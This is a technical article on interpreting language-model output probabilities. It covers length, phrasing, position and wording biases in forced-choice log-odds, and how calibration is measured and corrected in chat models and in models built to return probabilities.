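Yang and colleagues combined the two ideas by taking votes among sharpened responses, raising the probability of whole responses to the fourth power. They tested three models on three sets of problems. Sharpening can make each individual sample more likely to be correct, but the accuracy of the vote fell in seven of the nine combinations, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

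An example shows how both can be true. Suppose three correct solutions have a probability of 0.10 each, one wrong solution has 0.15, and hundreds of very unlikely attempts with scattered answers share the remaining 0.55. The correct answer leads by 0.30 to 0.15, so it will win a large enough vote. Raising every probability to the fourth power and rescaling leaves the scattered attempts with almost none. The correct answer rises to 0.37, but the wrong one rises to 0.63 and wins the vote. This happens because sharpening favours the most probable single text, even when another answer has a higher total probability across several texts. Sharpened samples are therefore a bad basis for estimating which kind of response a model favours, however useful they are for getting one good solution.

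Grouping responses also requires a judgement about which ones count as the same. Larsen used a language model as a judge to label each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance, and measured how often the label for a prompt changed over 20 runs across the four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed on 32% of prompts with one judge and 27.3% with another. For one request for copyrighted content, the runs gave 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant replies. Counting partial answers as compliance gives 18 to 2 in favour of complying, while counting them as refusals gives 13 to 7 in favour of refusing.

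## What besides preference changes the log-odds between two responses?

Two responses can differ in length and in how common their phrasing is, as well as in what they recommend, and one of them has to be listed first in a forced choice. Each of these differences changes the log-odds, often by more than the 0.405 of the running example, so a tester has to estimate their effects before treating the log-odds as a sign of belief or preference.

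### Length

Suppose a short response has 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and a long one has 40 tokens averaging −0.3. Their totals are −5 and −12, so the log-odds favour the short response by 7, or about 1,100 to 1. But the long response is more predictable per token, with a typical token probability of 0.74, against 0.61 for the short one.

Longer responses tend to have lower totals, and here the 30 extra tokens lower the total by 9 units. Length also affects options of only a word or two. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) had small models pick a description from a menu, and notes that "moves" is one token while "stays still" is three.

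Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives −0.5 and −0.3, which puts the long response ahead. But this can overcorrect, because the later tokens of a word are often nearly certain given the first. Suppose the tokens of a two-token word have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, and a one-token word has a probability of 0.10. The model is about twice as likely to write the one-token word, but the two-token word has the higher average log-probability (−1.52 against −2.30). *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports this problem in a grammar test where some singular verbs took two tokens and their plurals took one. After the early stages of training, the singular always had the higher average.

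Dividing by characters or bytes at least makes the result independent of how the vocabulary splits words. But in *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of Italian tests, dividing by bytes unexpectedly lowered most models' accuracy where the options differed slightly in length.

A cleaner solution is to write options with the same number of tokens, as *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) does with short technical answers such as "16-bit". Matching the token counts removes the effect of length, but a more common phrase still has an advantage, and the method is rarely practical for whole paragraphs.

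### Common and unusual phrasing

Some texts are likely after almost any prompt. To correct for this, testers subtract the log-probability that the response has after a neutral prompt, such as the bare word "Answer:". In the notation used so far, with $x_0$ for the neutral prompt, the corrected score is

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_0)$$

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) score in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) is a response's log-probability after the real prompt minus its log-probability after a neutral prompt. Suppose the short response has a log-probability of −5 after the real prompt and −9 after the neutral one, while the long response has −12 and −18. Their PMI scores are then 4 and 6.

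| Score | Short response | Long response | Ahead | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −5 | −12 | short, by 7 | How likely is the model to write exactly this text? |
| Per token | −0.5 | −0.3 | long, by 0.2 | How predictable is the text, token for token? |
| Baseline-corrected | 4 | 6 | long, by 2 | How much did this prompt raise the text's probability? |

The corrected score depends on the neutral prompt. If a different neutral prompt gave the long response a log-probability of −15, the long response would score 3 and the short response would be ahead by 1. Huynh first used a neutral prompt without the menu of options but later rejected it, because the menu affects how likely a model is to produce a given phrase. The replacement kept the menu and removed everything else about the question.

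Subtracting a baseline can also remove information the tester wanted to keep, because the baseline reflects both how common a phrase is and how common the thing it describes is. Suppose a model gives "a cold" a probability of 0.10 as a diagnosis before the prompt lists any symptoms and 0.30 afterwards, while a rare disease goes from 0.001 to 0.01. The uncorrected log-odds favour the cold by 3.4, but the corrected score favours the rare disease by 1.2, because the symptoms raised its probability tenfold and the cold's only threefold. A doctor who wanted to know which illness was more likely would still say the cold.

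None of the three scores is neutral. The total is lower for long or unusually worded responses. The per-token average is higher for responses padded with predictable tokens, and the baseline correction favours responses that were unlikely to begin with. Only the difference between totals is a log-odds that can be converted into a probability. Qian and colleagues note that a "probability" computed from the PMI score can exceed 1.

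The choice of score often changes the result. Huynh applied all three scores to the same choices, and they agreed on the chosen option only about 60% of the time. Qian and colleagues compared six Norwegian models under two test designs and got largely reversed rankings (a rank correlation of −0.6). The designs also differed in several ways besides the score, including whether the models answered with letters, so we can't attribute the reversal to the score alone.

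There is no agreed rule for choosing a score. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) divides the total log-probability by the number of characters on five benchmarks, subtracts a baseline on three, and uses the plain total on one. The total is the right score for explaining what a model writes, because the software applies no correction when it picks tokens. For claims about what a model prefers, it seems sensible to compute at least two scores and make no claim if they rank the two responses differently.

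### Formatting

Formatting has the same kind of effect as phrasing. If a model usually gives a probability of 0.50 to opening its reply with a plain word and 0.02 to opening with a bullet point, the bullet point alone lowers the log-odds of a bulleted response by 3.2 units. The capital letters in Pasternak's emphasis test are another example.

The usual remedy is to give both responses the same format, including the spaces. Huynh split each option into tokens inside the full prompt, because a leading space changes the token count. Huynh also presented the same options with the labels written as "(A)" and as "A", and the models made the same choice in both formats only 64.9% of the time.

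### Position and label

Forced choice with letters avoids most of these problems, because "A" and "B" are equally long and about equally common. But the model may favour the first slot, or the letter A, regardless of which option is there. The standard correction is to ask twice, swapping the options the second time.

Suppose an option gets a probability of 0.70 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. Let $c$ be the part of its log-odds that depends on content and $b$ the part that depends on place, which helps the option in the first slot and hurts it in the second:

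$$c + b = \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} = 0.847 \qquad c - b = \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} = -0.201$$

Half the sum gives $c = 0.32$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.58. Half the difference gives $b = 0.52$. Position therefore matters more than content here, and greedy decoding would pick whichever option came first.

Swapping the texts leaves the label "A" in the first slot, so $b$ combines the effects of slot and label. To separate them, the tester would also have to run versions where the first option is labeled "B".

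The correction works on log-odds and less well on probabilities. Averaging 0.70 and 0.45 gives 0.575, which is close enough to 0.58. But if $b$ were 4 and $c$ were 0.405, the option would have a probability of 0.988 in the first slot and 0.027 in the second. These average to 0.507, and a lead of 60 to 40 would look like a tie. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of models that judge pairs of answers, derives the size of this loss. For small $c$, averaging probabilities shrinks the lead by a factor of

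$$1 - \tanh^2(b/2)$$

which is 0.93 for a position effect of 0.52 and 0.07 for one of 4. Converting each order to log-odds before averaging avoids the loss. A tester who has only sampled answers can do the same with the frequencies from each order, provided that neither is 0 or 1.

For questions with more than two options, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) rotates the list so that every option appears in every position once. It counts a question as flipping if the model chooses an option with different content in different rotations, so a model that always answers A flips on every question. Accuracy can differ between any two rotations by at most the share of questions that flip, which is 9 percentage points if 9% flip.

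A tester may not need to try every order of the options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had models grade answers by picking a score from a list, and varied the order of the scores. Averaging over about three random orders gave most of the achievable improvement in agreement with human graders.

This assumes that $b$ is the same for every question, which it may not be. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) asked a model to compare pairs of statements in both orders, in two political science studies. The average position effect was 3.6 percentage points towards the second statement in one study and 0.3 points in the other, but the winner still changed with the order on 8.8% and 8.5% of pairs. Repeating identical requests changed the winner 1.4% of the time, so most of those flips probably came from the order. Position effects can therefore go in opposite directions on different pairs and average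 close to zero, so it is safer to swap the order for every pair than to measure $b$ once and subtract it.

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 multiple-choice questions, with a separate term for how much each language model favours each answer position. Leaving this term out only lowered the share of answers predicted correctly from 70.7% to 70.6%. But the statistical model has another position-based term, for questions that are too hard for the language model, which could have accounted for the effect, so the small drop isn't good evidence that position hardly matters.

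In the worst cases, the letter a model chooses carries no information about content. Huynh also ran the menu task with lettered options on Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. In all 32 combinations of model, menu and label style, the choice of content was no more consistent across orderings than chance. In 11 of them, the model gave the same letter every time. When the same models had to answer with the option's text, their choices did depend on the question for one of the four menus.

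This may be mostly a weakness of small models. Qian and colleagues found that lettered options were the least informative format for models with 2 billion parameters but more competitive for models with 7 billion or more, though they tested only three of the larger models.

### Probability outside the menu

The log-odds between A and B leave out the probability of all other tokens. This doesn't matter if that probability is tiny, or if the other tokens would lead to A and B in the same proportion. But suppose a model gives A 0.30, B 0.28 and the word "I" 0.42. The log-odds slightly favour A, but greedy decoding picks "I", which could begin "I'd go with B" or "I can't choose".

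Fei and colleagues designed their prompt to keep the model's probability on the permitted letters, and on average only 0.56% fell outside them. Testers with less careful prompts should add up the probabilities of each label's variants (such as "A" with and without a leading space), measure how much probability remains outside the labels, and distrust the log-odds if that amount is large.

Some providers return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so an answer letter may be missing. Fei and colleagues give a missing letter a probability of zero, which would make its log-odds infinite. The missing letter can't be more probable than the 20th token, so a tester can use that token's probability as an upper limit.

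### PriceBench

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) shows how far an option's position can determine a model's choice. Kireyev gave 28 models from eight providers 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, half with two options and half with three. Each hotel came with a price, star rating, review score and seven other attributes. Every model saw each set of hotels in two orders and answered under greedy decoding, with instructions to reply with only a letter.

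Kireyev calls five models position-locked because they took the first option more than 85% of the time. Over all the tasks, the rate was 100% for Llama 3.2 1B, 99.5% for Mistral 7B, 98.5% for Qwen3 0.6B, and 88.2% for both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. All five are small open-weight models, although some equally small ones did respond to the hotels. The other 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, stayed below the cutoff, but some still strongly favored one position. Mistral-Nemo 12B took the first option 80.7% of the time and Qwen3 4B only 22.7%.

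Kireyev then sampled from the five locked models at a temperature of 0.7 to check for a preference that greedy decoding didn't reveal. The table shows how often the models chose the first-listed option on the two-option tasks.

| Model | Greedy | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.3% | 89.2% |
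| Qwen3 0.6B | 97.8% | 52.2% |

Four of the models hardly changed. Raising the temperature shrinks the effects of position and content by the same factor. If position contributes 4 to the log-odds and content contributes 0.1, sampling still mostly produces the first option, and the few exceptions are only weak evidence of which hotel the model prefers.

Qwen3 0.6B took the first option almost every time under greedy decoding but only about half the time when sampled. A very small lead for the first slot on nearly every task would produce this pattern. The model also showed little preference between the options themselves. Price and quality explained almost none of its sampled choices, with a fit of 0.03, compared with 0.11 and 0.28 for the two unlocked comparison models. Under greedy decoding, Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B look almost equally locked, although Qwen is close to indifferent between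 the slots and Llama strongly favours the first.

The sampling test was weaker than it could have been. A temperature of 0.7 still makes the distribution sharper than the model's own. Kireyev also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens once the others account for 95% of the probability. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, the two settings together remove any second option with a probability below about 0.11 at temperature 1. The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models showed a slight tendency to avoid high prices, which Kireyev considered too weak to use. Kireyev could have tested the models more directly by reading the logits in both orders and computing $c$, since all five have open weights.

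### Changes in wording

Rewording a prompt can also change the log-odds. A tester can try both orders of two options but not every paraphrase of a question, so the best available correction is to average the log-odds over several wordings and report the spread. Qian and colleagues found that several prompts gave a more reliable signal than one, for both small and larger models.

Adding a single sentence to the prompt can change which response a model chooses. Huynh added one to the menu task, telling the model that the other person would consider every possible pair of objects. This changed about one choice in six overall, and 38% of the largest model's choices.

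Kireyev tested six models with different versions of the hotel prompt and estimated how strongly price affected each one's choices. For Gemma2 9B, the estimates imply these log-odds against a hotel that costs twice as much as an otherwise identical one:

| Prompt | Log-odds against the dearer hotel |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.9 |
| Hotels as structured data (JSON) | 5.0 |
| Price at the top of each description | 2.6 |
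| Booking for a "value-conscious" client | 1.4 |

Kireyev fitted these figures to greedy choices over many tasks, so they describe how consistently the choices followed price, not the model's token probabilities. The cheaper hotel is always the more likely choice, but by very different margins. Oddly, price affected the model's choices least when it was booking for someone who cared about value. Putting the price first or switching to structured data doesn't change the hotels, so the differences those changes produce can't reflect a different preference.

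Changing the form of a question can make a model contradict itself. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 709 fables, each with five possible morals. One version of the test replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options", and another asked about each moral separately, as true or false. GPT-4o usually picked one of the wrong morals in the first version, and about 21% of those picks were morals it had called false in the second. The figure for DeepSeek V3 was 49%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

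Some of this inconsistency arises because a forced-choice question is about which option is best, while a true-or-false question is about whether an option is good enough. A model can give one moral a much higher probability than the others and still reject all of them when asked about each separately, so even a large log-odds in a forced choice doesn't show that the model would endorse the moral it chose.

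### Why greedy answers hide some effects and follow others

Greedy decoding shows only the sign of $c + b$ in one order and of $c - b$ in the other. If the content effect is larger in magnitude, the same option wins in both orders and the position effect doesn't show. If the position effect is larger, it determines the answer in both orders. The table compares an option that has a positive content effect with an alternative.

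| Content effect | Position effect | Probability when first | Probability when second | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 3 | 0.9995 | 0.83 | this option in both orders |
| 0.405 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.58 | this option in both orders |
| 0.405 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.48 | whichever is first |
| 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.49 | whichever is first |

The position effect is 30 times as large in the top row as in the bottom row, yet a greedy test would find no position bias there. In the bottom row, a trivial effect makes the model pick the same position in both orders, as if position alone decided its choice. So a model that passes a swap test under greedy decoding may still have a strong position bias, which will decide its answers when the options are more evenly matched. Similarly, a model whose greedy choice stays the same after a change in wording may still be strongly affected by wording.

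Near-ties seem to be common among the comparisons that flip. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two older OpenAI models score answers separately and also pick the better of each pair. The average scores for the two sides differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and the models' picks often flipped on questions where the scores were almost equal. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) treats a verdict that reverses with the order as a comparison the model can't resolve, and reports these cases separately because averaging would hide them.

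This is reasonable when a tester has only greedy verdicts, but it can discard a real lead. The option with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.45 would count as unresolved, even though its order-averaged log-odds of 0.32 are not far below those of the running example. Reading the logits takes the same two runs and gives the size of both effects.

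## Are the probabilities behind the choice calibrated?

Suppose a tester has controlled for length, phrasing and position, and the model still gives the first response a probability of 0.60. If the two responses are rival answers to a factual question, the tester can check that number. This requires collecting many questions on which the model gave its pick about 0.60 and counting how many picks were right. If about 60% were, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 45% were, it is overconfident, and if 80% were, it is underconfident.

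### Calibration error and the Brier score

To get a single figure for all levels, testers sort the answers into bins by probability. In each bin they take the gap between the average probability and the share of right answers, and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{average probability}_b\,\bigr|$$

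The Brier score is the average of $(p-o)^2$ over individual answers, where $p$ is the probability given to the pick and $o$ is 1 if the pick was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose the model gives its pick a probability of 0.60 on each of 100 questions, and 60 of the picks are right. The squared error is $(0.60-1)^2 = 0.16$ for each right pick and $0.60^2 = 0.36$ for each wrong one, so the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.24. If a user sees only greedy answers, gets the same one every time, and concludes that the model is certain, they are setting $p = 1$. The squared error is then 0 for each right pick and 1 for each wrong one, which raises the Brier score to 0.40.

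| How the user reads the pick | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| As 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 |
| As certain, because the output never varies | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The picks are the same in both rows. The Brier scores differ by 0.16, which is the square of the calibration error. This difference comes entirely from treating a fixed output as a certain one.

The other 0.24 remains even with perfect calibration, because the model gives the same probability, 0.60, to the 60 right picks and the 40 wrong ones. A model that gave 0.70 on half of the questions and 0.50 on the other half, and was right at those rates, would also have a calibration error of zero, but its Brier score would be 0.23. A common measure of how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one,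 which is 50% if the probabilities are assigned at random.

A model's probabilities can be badly calibrated and still perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.9 to its answer whenever the answer is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. Anyone who knows this pattern can spot every error.

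### What the 0.60 has to match

So far we have compared the 0.60 with a fact about the world, but we could also compare it with people's judgement (whether 60% of readers pick the first response) or with the model's own future behaviour (whether it gives the first response in 60% of runs). Good calibration against one of these implies little about the others. For example, if 60% of people believe a myth and a model gives it 0.60, the probability matches public opinion even though the myth is false.

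Some choices have no correct answer. If the two responses are names for a cat, calling the model's probability of 0.60 for one of them "overconfident" makes no sense until someone specifies whose judgement or which behaviour that probability is supposed to predict.

For one-token answers sampled at temperature 1, the model's probabilities trivially match its own behaviour, because the software draws each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. This match doesn't show whether the answers are true. Under greedy decoding, the probabilities no longer match the behaviour, because the software always picks the most probable token. A user who treats the greedy pick as certain will correctly predict what the model outputs next time but overestimate how often such answers are true.

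For longer answers, the model doesn't calculate a single probability for the kind of answer it will give. Its calibration against facts also depends on whether it could predict its own answers.

### Why predicting text rewards calibration

During its first stage of training, a model predicts each next token in a text. Its penalty at each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Suppose that sentences of a certain kind continue with one word 60% of the time and another 40%, and nothing in the earlier text shows which it will be. If the model gives the first word probability $q$ and the second $1-q$, its average penalty is $-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$.

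| Probability given to the first word | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 |

The average penalty is lowest at 0.60, so training pushes the model towards the true frequency whether its probability is too high or too low. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is another example. But this is the frequency of words in text, so it matches the facts only as far as the text does.

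Chat models then go through further training, often by reinforcement learning, in which they produce answers and receive rewards. Suppose an answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the first response is right 60% of the time. A model that gives the first response with probability $q$ gets an average reward of $0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$, which is highest at $q = 1$. The training therefore pushes the model to always give the answer that is more likely to be right, and its probabilities stop reflecting how often that answer is right. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, which limits this effect but doesn't reverse it.

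Researchers have known about the contrast between the two stages for years. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Plaut and colleagues point out that this result covers a single series of models, and that the one fine-tuned model in the paper was quite miscalibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) also found good calibration on a multiple-choice exam before the later training and worse calibration after it.

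### Calibration over meanings

The argument about penalties applies to single tokens, such as a choice between "A" and "B". It does not cover a question that the model can answer with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a whole sentence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* whether base models are also calibrated over meanings, with all wordings of the same answer grouped together.

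Their theory starts from a model whose favourite answer has a total probability of 0.70, summed over all its wordings, on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its penalty by about 0.02 per question if it shifted some probability away from every wording of that answer whenever the total was near 0.70. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would help. They also assume that training finds every such improvement that is easy for the model to learn, but they have only partial theoretical support for this.

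To make the adjustment, the model has to shift probability at the first token, before it has written the answer. It can do that only if it can predict from the question alone how its answers would divide among the possible meanings. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but much less plausible for a mathematics problem that the model solves step by step, because the final answer depends on work it hasn't done yet.

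To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of trivia questions and two of mathematics problems. For each question they took 50 samples at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and treated the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence in that group's answer.

| Model and style of answer | What the theory predicts | What they found |
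|---|---|---|
| Base model, answering in a word or a sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated, including models under 1 billion parameters |
| Chat model, any style | No reason to expect calibration | Many miscalibrated, mostly overconfident |
| Base or chat model, reasoning step by step | No reason to expect calibration | Poorly calibrated on mathematics |

The confidence measure is biased slightly upward, which makes the good calibration results more convincing. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common answer in 50 samples still makes up about 56% of them on average, so a perfectly calibrated model should look slightly overconfident.

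They also compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and one trained further to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A version that was also trained with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs, was significantly miscalibrated. Imitation training, unlike preference optimisation, uses the same penalty as ordinary text prediction, so the kind of later training seems to matter more than the chat format. However, this comparison covers only one family of models.

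Reasoning step by step made base models underconfident on the easier mathematics set. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead over many different wrong answers. An answer that appears in 60% of runs might then be right nearly every time. Chat models reasoning step by step were underconfident on the easier set and overconfident on the harder one. A tester who samples a reasoning model 100 times and gets a 60-to-40 split therefore can't assume that the more common answer has a 60% chance of being right, or even tell whether the chance is higher or lower, without checking the model's answers to similar questions.

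To test the proposed cause more directly, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of several base models to predict, immediately after the question, the distribution of the model's own final answers. Models whose add-ons did this well were also better calibrated. The task didn't require the right answer, so the result links calibration against facts to a model's ability to predict its own behaviour.

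### Chat models are overconfident but still informative

Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, with up to 6,000 questions from each and two phrasings of the instructions. Each model answered under greedy decoding, and the researchers recorded the probability of the letter it chose, which the answer alone does not show.

Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with 14 models). But the probabilities did separate right answers from wrong ones, and more accurate models separated them better (the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83). The table shows five of the models.

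| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

The weakest model's probability was practically useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one about six times out of seven. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) reach the same conclusions in the journal version, which covers 15 models.

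A chat model's picks at a probability of 0.60 are probably right less than 60% of the time, but they are more likely to be wrong than its picks at 0.99, so the probabilities can help decide when the model should decline to answer. Plaut and colleagues used only 20 labelled questions to choose a cutoff below which the model should decline. The cutoff substantially improved scores on tests that deducted one or two points for each wrong answer.

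### Questions that state the odds

For most questions, we can measure how often a model's answers are right, but we don't know what probability it should have given each one. Some prompts do include enough information to work out the right probability. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested prompts like this in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*. In one, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles and grabs a marble, and the next word is its colour. The probability of "red" should be about 0.50, but GPT-4o gave it 0.997.

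The study tested twelve chat models on 165,000 marble problems, 33,600 similar word problems and 4,500 problems about picking a whole number from a range. The prompts included an instruction to match outputs to the numbers in the text. The score is the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so 0 is perfect. If there are 51 marbles of one colour and 98 of the other, a model that puts all its probability on the more common colour scores 0.48, and one that puts it all on the rarer colour scores 0.93.

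| Model or rule | Average distance on marble problems |
|---|---|
| Always give 0.70 to the commoner colour | 0.15 |
| Random probabilities | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 |
| Give everything to the commoner colour | 0.47 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 0.55 |

Even the best model did worse than random numbers. Most of the error came from putting too much probability on one option. The chat versions' probabilities were much more concentrated than those of the base versions of the same models. On the marble problems, the entropy fell by an average of 0.50 bits, to about 47% of the right amount. The base versions weren't a good alternative here, because they gave only 30% to 54% of their probability to the two colours, which makes the split between the colours hard to interpret.

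Order and wording also sometimes outweighed the number of marbles of each colour. When the sentence mentioned purple marbles before white ones, GPT-4o-mini gave purple most of the probability in all 100 problems, although white was more common in half of them. When white came first, it favoured the more common colour in 99 of the 100. Position bias can therefore occur without lettered options, and its size can depend on the particular words.

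Kensho's follow-up, *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), tested several newer models on 10,000 new problems each. None was close to calibrated. GPT-5.2 always favoured the more common colour, and GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured the first one mentioned. The GPT-5 results were obtained with reasoning switched off, because OpenAI doesn't provide probabilities otherwise.

Some of this may not be a mistake. If the model's task is to guess the colour, "red" is the better guess when 99 of the 197 marbles are red, and some researchers argue that the probabilities a model uses to write text shouldn't be calibrated. But that defence applies only to models like GPT-5.2 that pick the more common colour, not to GPT-4.1-mini, whose choice depends on the word order of the sentence.

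*Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model on ten requests whose outcomes have known probabilities, such as flipping a coin or rolling a die. Each request had a plain version and a version that asked for a fair or random result, with five samples per version. Every answer was a possible outcome, but the models' probabilities were far from the correct ones.

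| Request | Right probability | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, fair or random | DeepSeek, plain | DeepSeek, fair or random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 | 0.3 | 0.593 |
| Pick a card | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.994 |

Each figure is the average probability of the model's answer. At the providers' default settings, both models said "heads" in all ten coin flips and "4" in all ten die rolls. Asking for fairness helped GPT-4.1 a little and made DeepSeek worse on the die and the cards.

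Five samples per prompt is very few, although the token probabilities partly make up for this. One of the DeepSeek figures is also hard to believe. A model that gave "4" a probability of 0.3 would roll it five times out of five only about once in 400 attempts, yet it did so with the plain prompt. The probabilities the service returned may not be the ones it sampled from. If they aren't, even the match between a token's probability and how often the model produces it, which should hold by construction at temperature 1, depends on the provider.

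The coin test shows that a chat model can give one of two responses a probability of 0.999 even when a careful person would call them equally good. In the running example, then, a large lead in log-odds is no better evidence of a reason for the choice than the fixed greedy answer was.

### Correcting the numbers with a temperature

Miscalibrated probabilities are usually corrected by fitting a temperature, a number that divides the logits. The tester chooses the temperature that gives the lowest average penalty on questions with known answers. For instance, if the picks to which a model gives a probability of 0.90 are right only 75% of the time, their log-odds should be 1.10 instead of 2.20, so the right temperature is 2.

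This use of temperature changes how a reader should interpret the probabilities. It leaves the greedy choice unchanged and has nothing to do with sampling. It also can't fix a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, as the models in the next part show.

### Models built to return probabilities

Since September 2026, developers have released models built solely to return a probability for each option in a list. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of early studies, the company TypeSafe opened access to one, Jev, on 15 September. TypeSafe says it trained Jev with Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD), but has not published the reward, the data or the architecture. Laya, an open-weights rival, and the *Chinese Decision* models mentioned earlier also received this type of training.

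In *Chinese Decision*'s version, the training software adds random noise to the logits, scores each resulting set of probabilities against the right answer, and moves the model towards the sets that scored above average. The main part of the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so the expected reward in the earlier example is highest at $q = 0.60$, not at $q = 1$. Reinforcement learning can therefore preserve calibration if it rewards the probabilities instead of the picks.

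It is still unclear whether RLCD is the reason these models are calibrated. The *Chinese Decision* models also learned from 13 million labelled decisions with the ordinary penalty, which itself rewards calibration. The developers didn't train versions of the two larger models without RLCD to compare them with. Of the three models that make only decisions, the smallest had no RLCD and has the lowest overall calibration error.

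The developers fitted a temperature for each of these three models on 1,993 held-out decisions and got 1.108, 1.075 and 1.025, from the smallest model to the largest. These corrections are mild, and even a temperature of 1.108 only changes a probability of 0.60 to 0.59. The table shows how the correction affects the smallest model's calibration error.

| Type of decision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
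| All | 1.07% | 0.28% |
| General | 3.03% | 1.69% |
| Medical | 0.17% | 1.13% |
| Legal | 5.70% | 4.03% |
| Financial | 1.50% | 3.06% |

The overall error of 0.28% is lower than the error in any of the four fields. The model was still overconfident on general questions but had become underconfident on medical and financial ones, and these errors cancel when all the answers go into the same bins. A single calibration figure for a mixed set of questions can therefore look much better than the figure for any one subject.

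Results for Jev are similarly mixed. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.028 over 279,925 answers pooled from 22 datasets. The average error per dataset, over a wider set of 33, was 0.074, almost the same as the 0.075 for the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. On questions about which of several labels apply to a text, Jev answered yes too readily and did worse than Qwen, with an error of 0.168 against 0.119. One of these tests asked which of 28 emotions a comment expresses, which is a matter of human judgement rather than fact. On that test, the best cutoff for counting an emotion as present was typically about 0.86, so an emotion that Jev rated at 0.60 would usually not have counted.

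The most thorough check so far is Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, which compares Jev with several versions of Laya. Each model had to identify what a user was asking for, out of five options, in 2,000 short requests in Portuguese and the same number in English. Brom used half of the requests to fit temperatures and the other half to measure the results. (Brom's Brier scores add up the squared errors of all the options, so on a two-option question they would be twice as large as those in the worked example.)

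| Model and language | Fitted temperature | Calibration error as returned | Calibration error after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, English | none | 0.019 | none |
| Laya multilingual, Portuguese | 1.77 | 0.110 | 0.045 |
| Laya English, English | 0.75 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| Laya typed-decisions, English | 0.40 | 0.232 | 0.022 |

A temperature above 1 means the model was overconfident, and one below 1 means it was underconfident. If these corrections carried over to the running example, a probability of 0.60 would become 0.56 for the multilingual version and 0.73 for the typed-decisions version. The same probability therefore needs a different correction for each model, even though the training of all these models was meant to produce calibrated probabilities.

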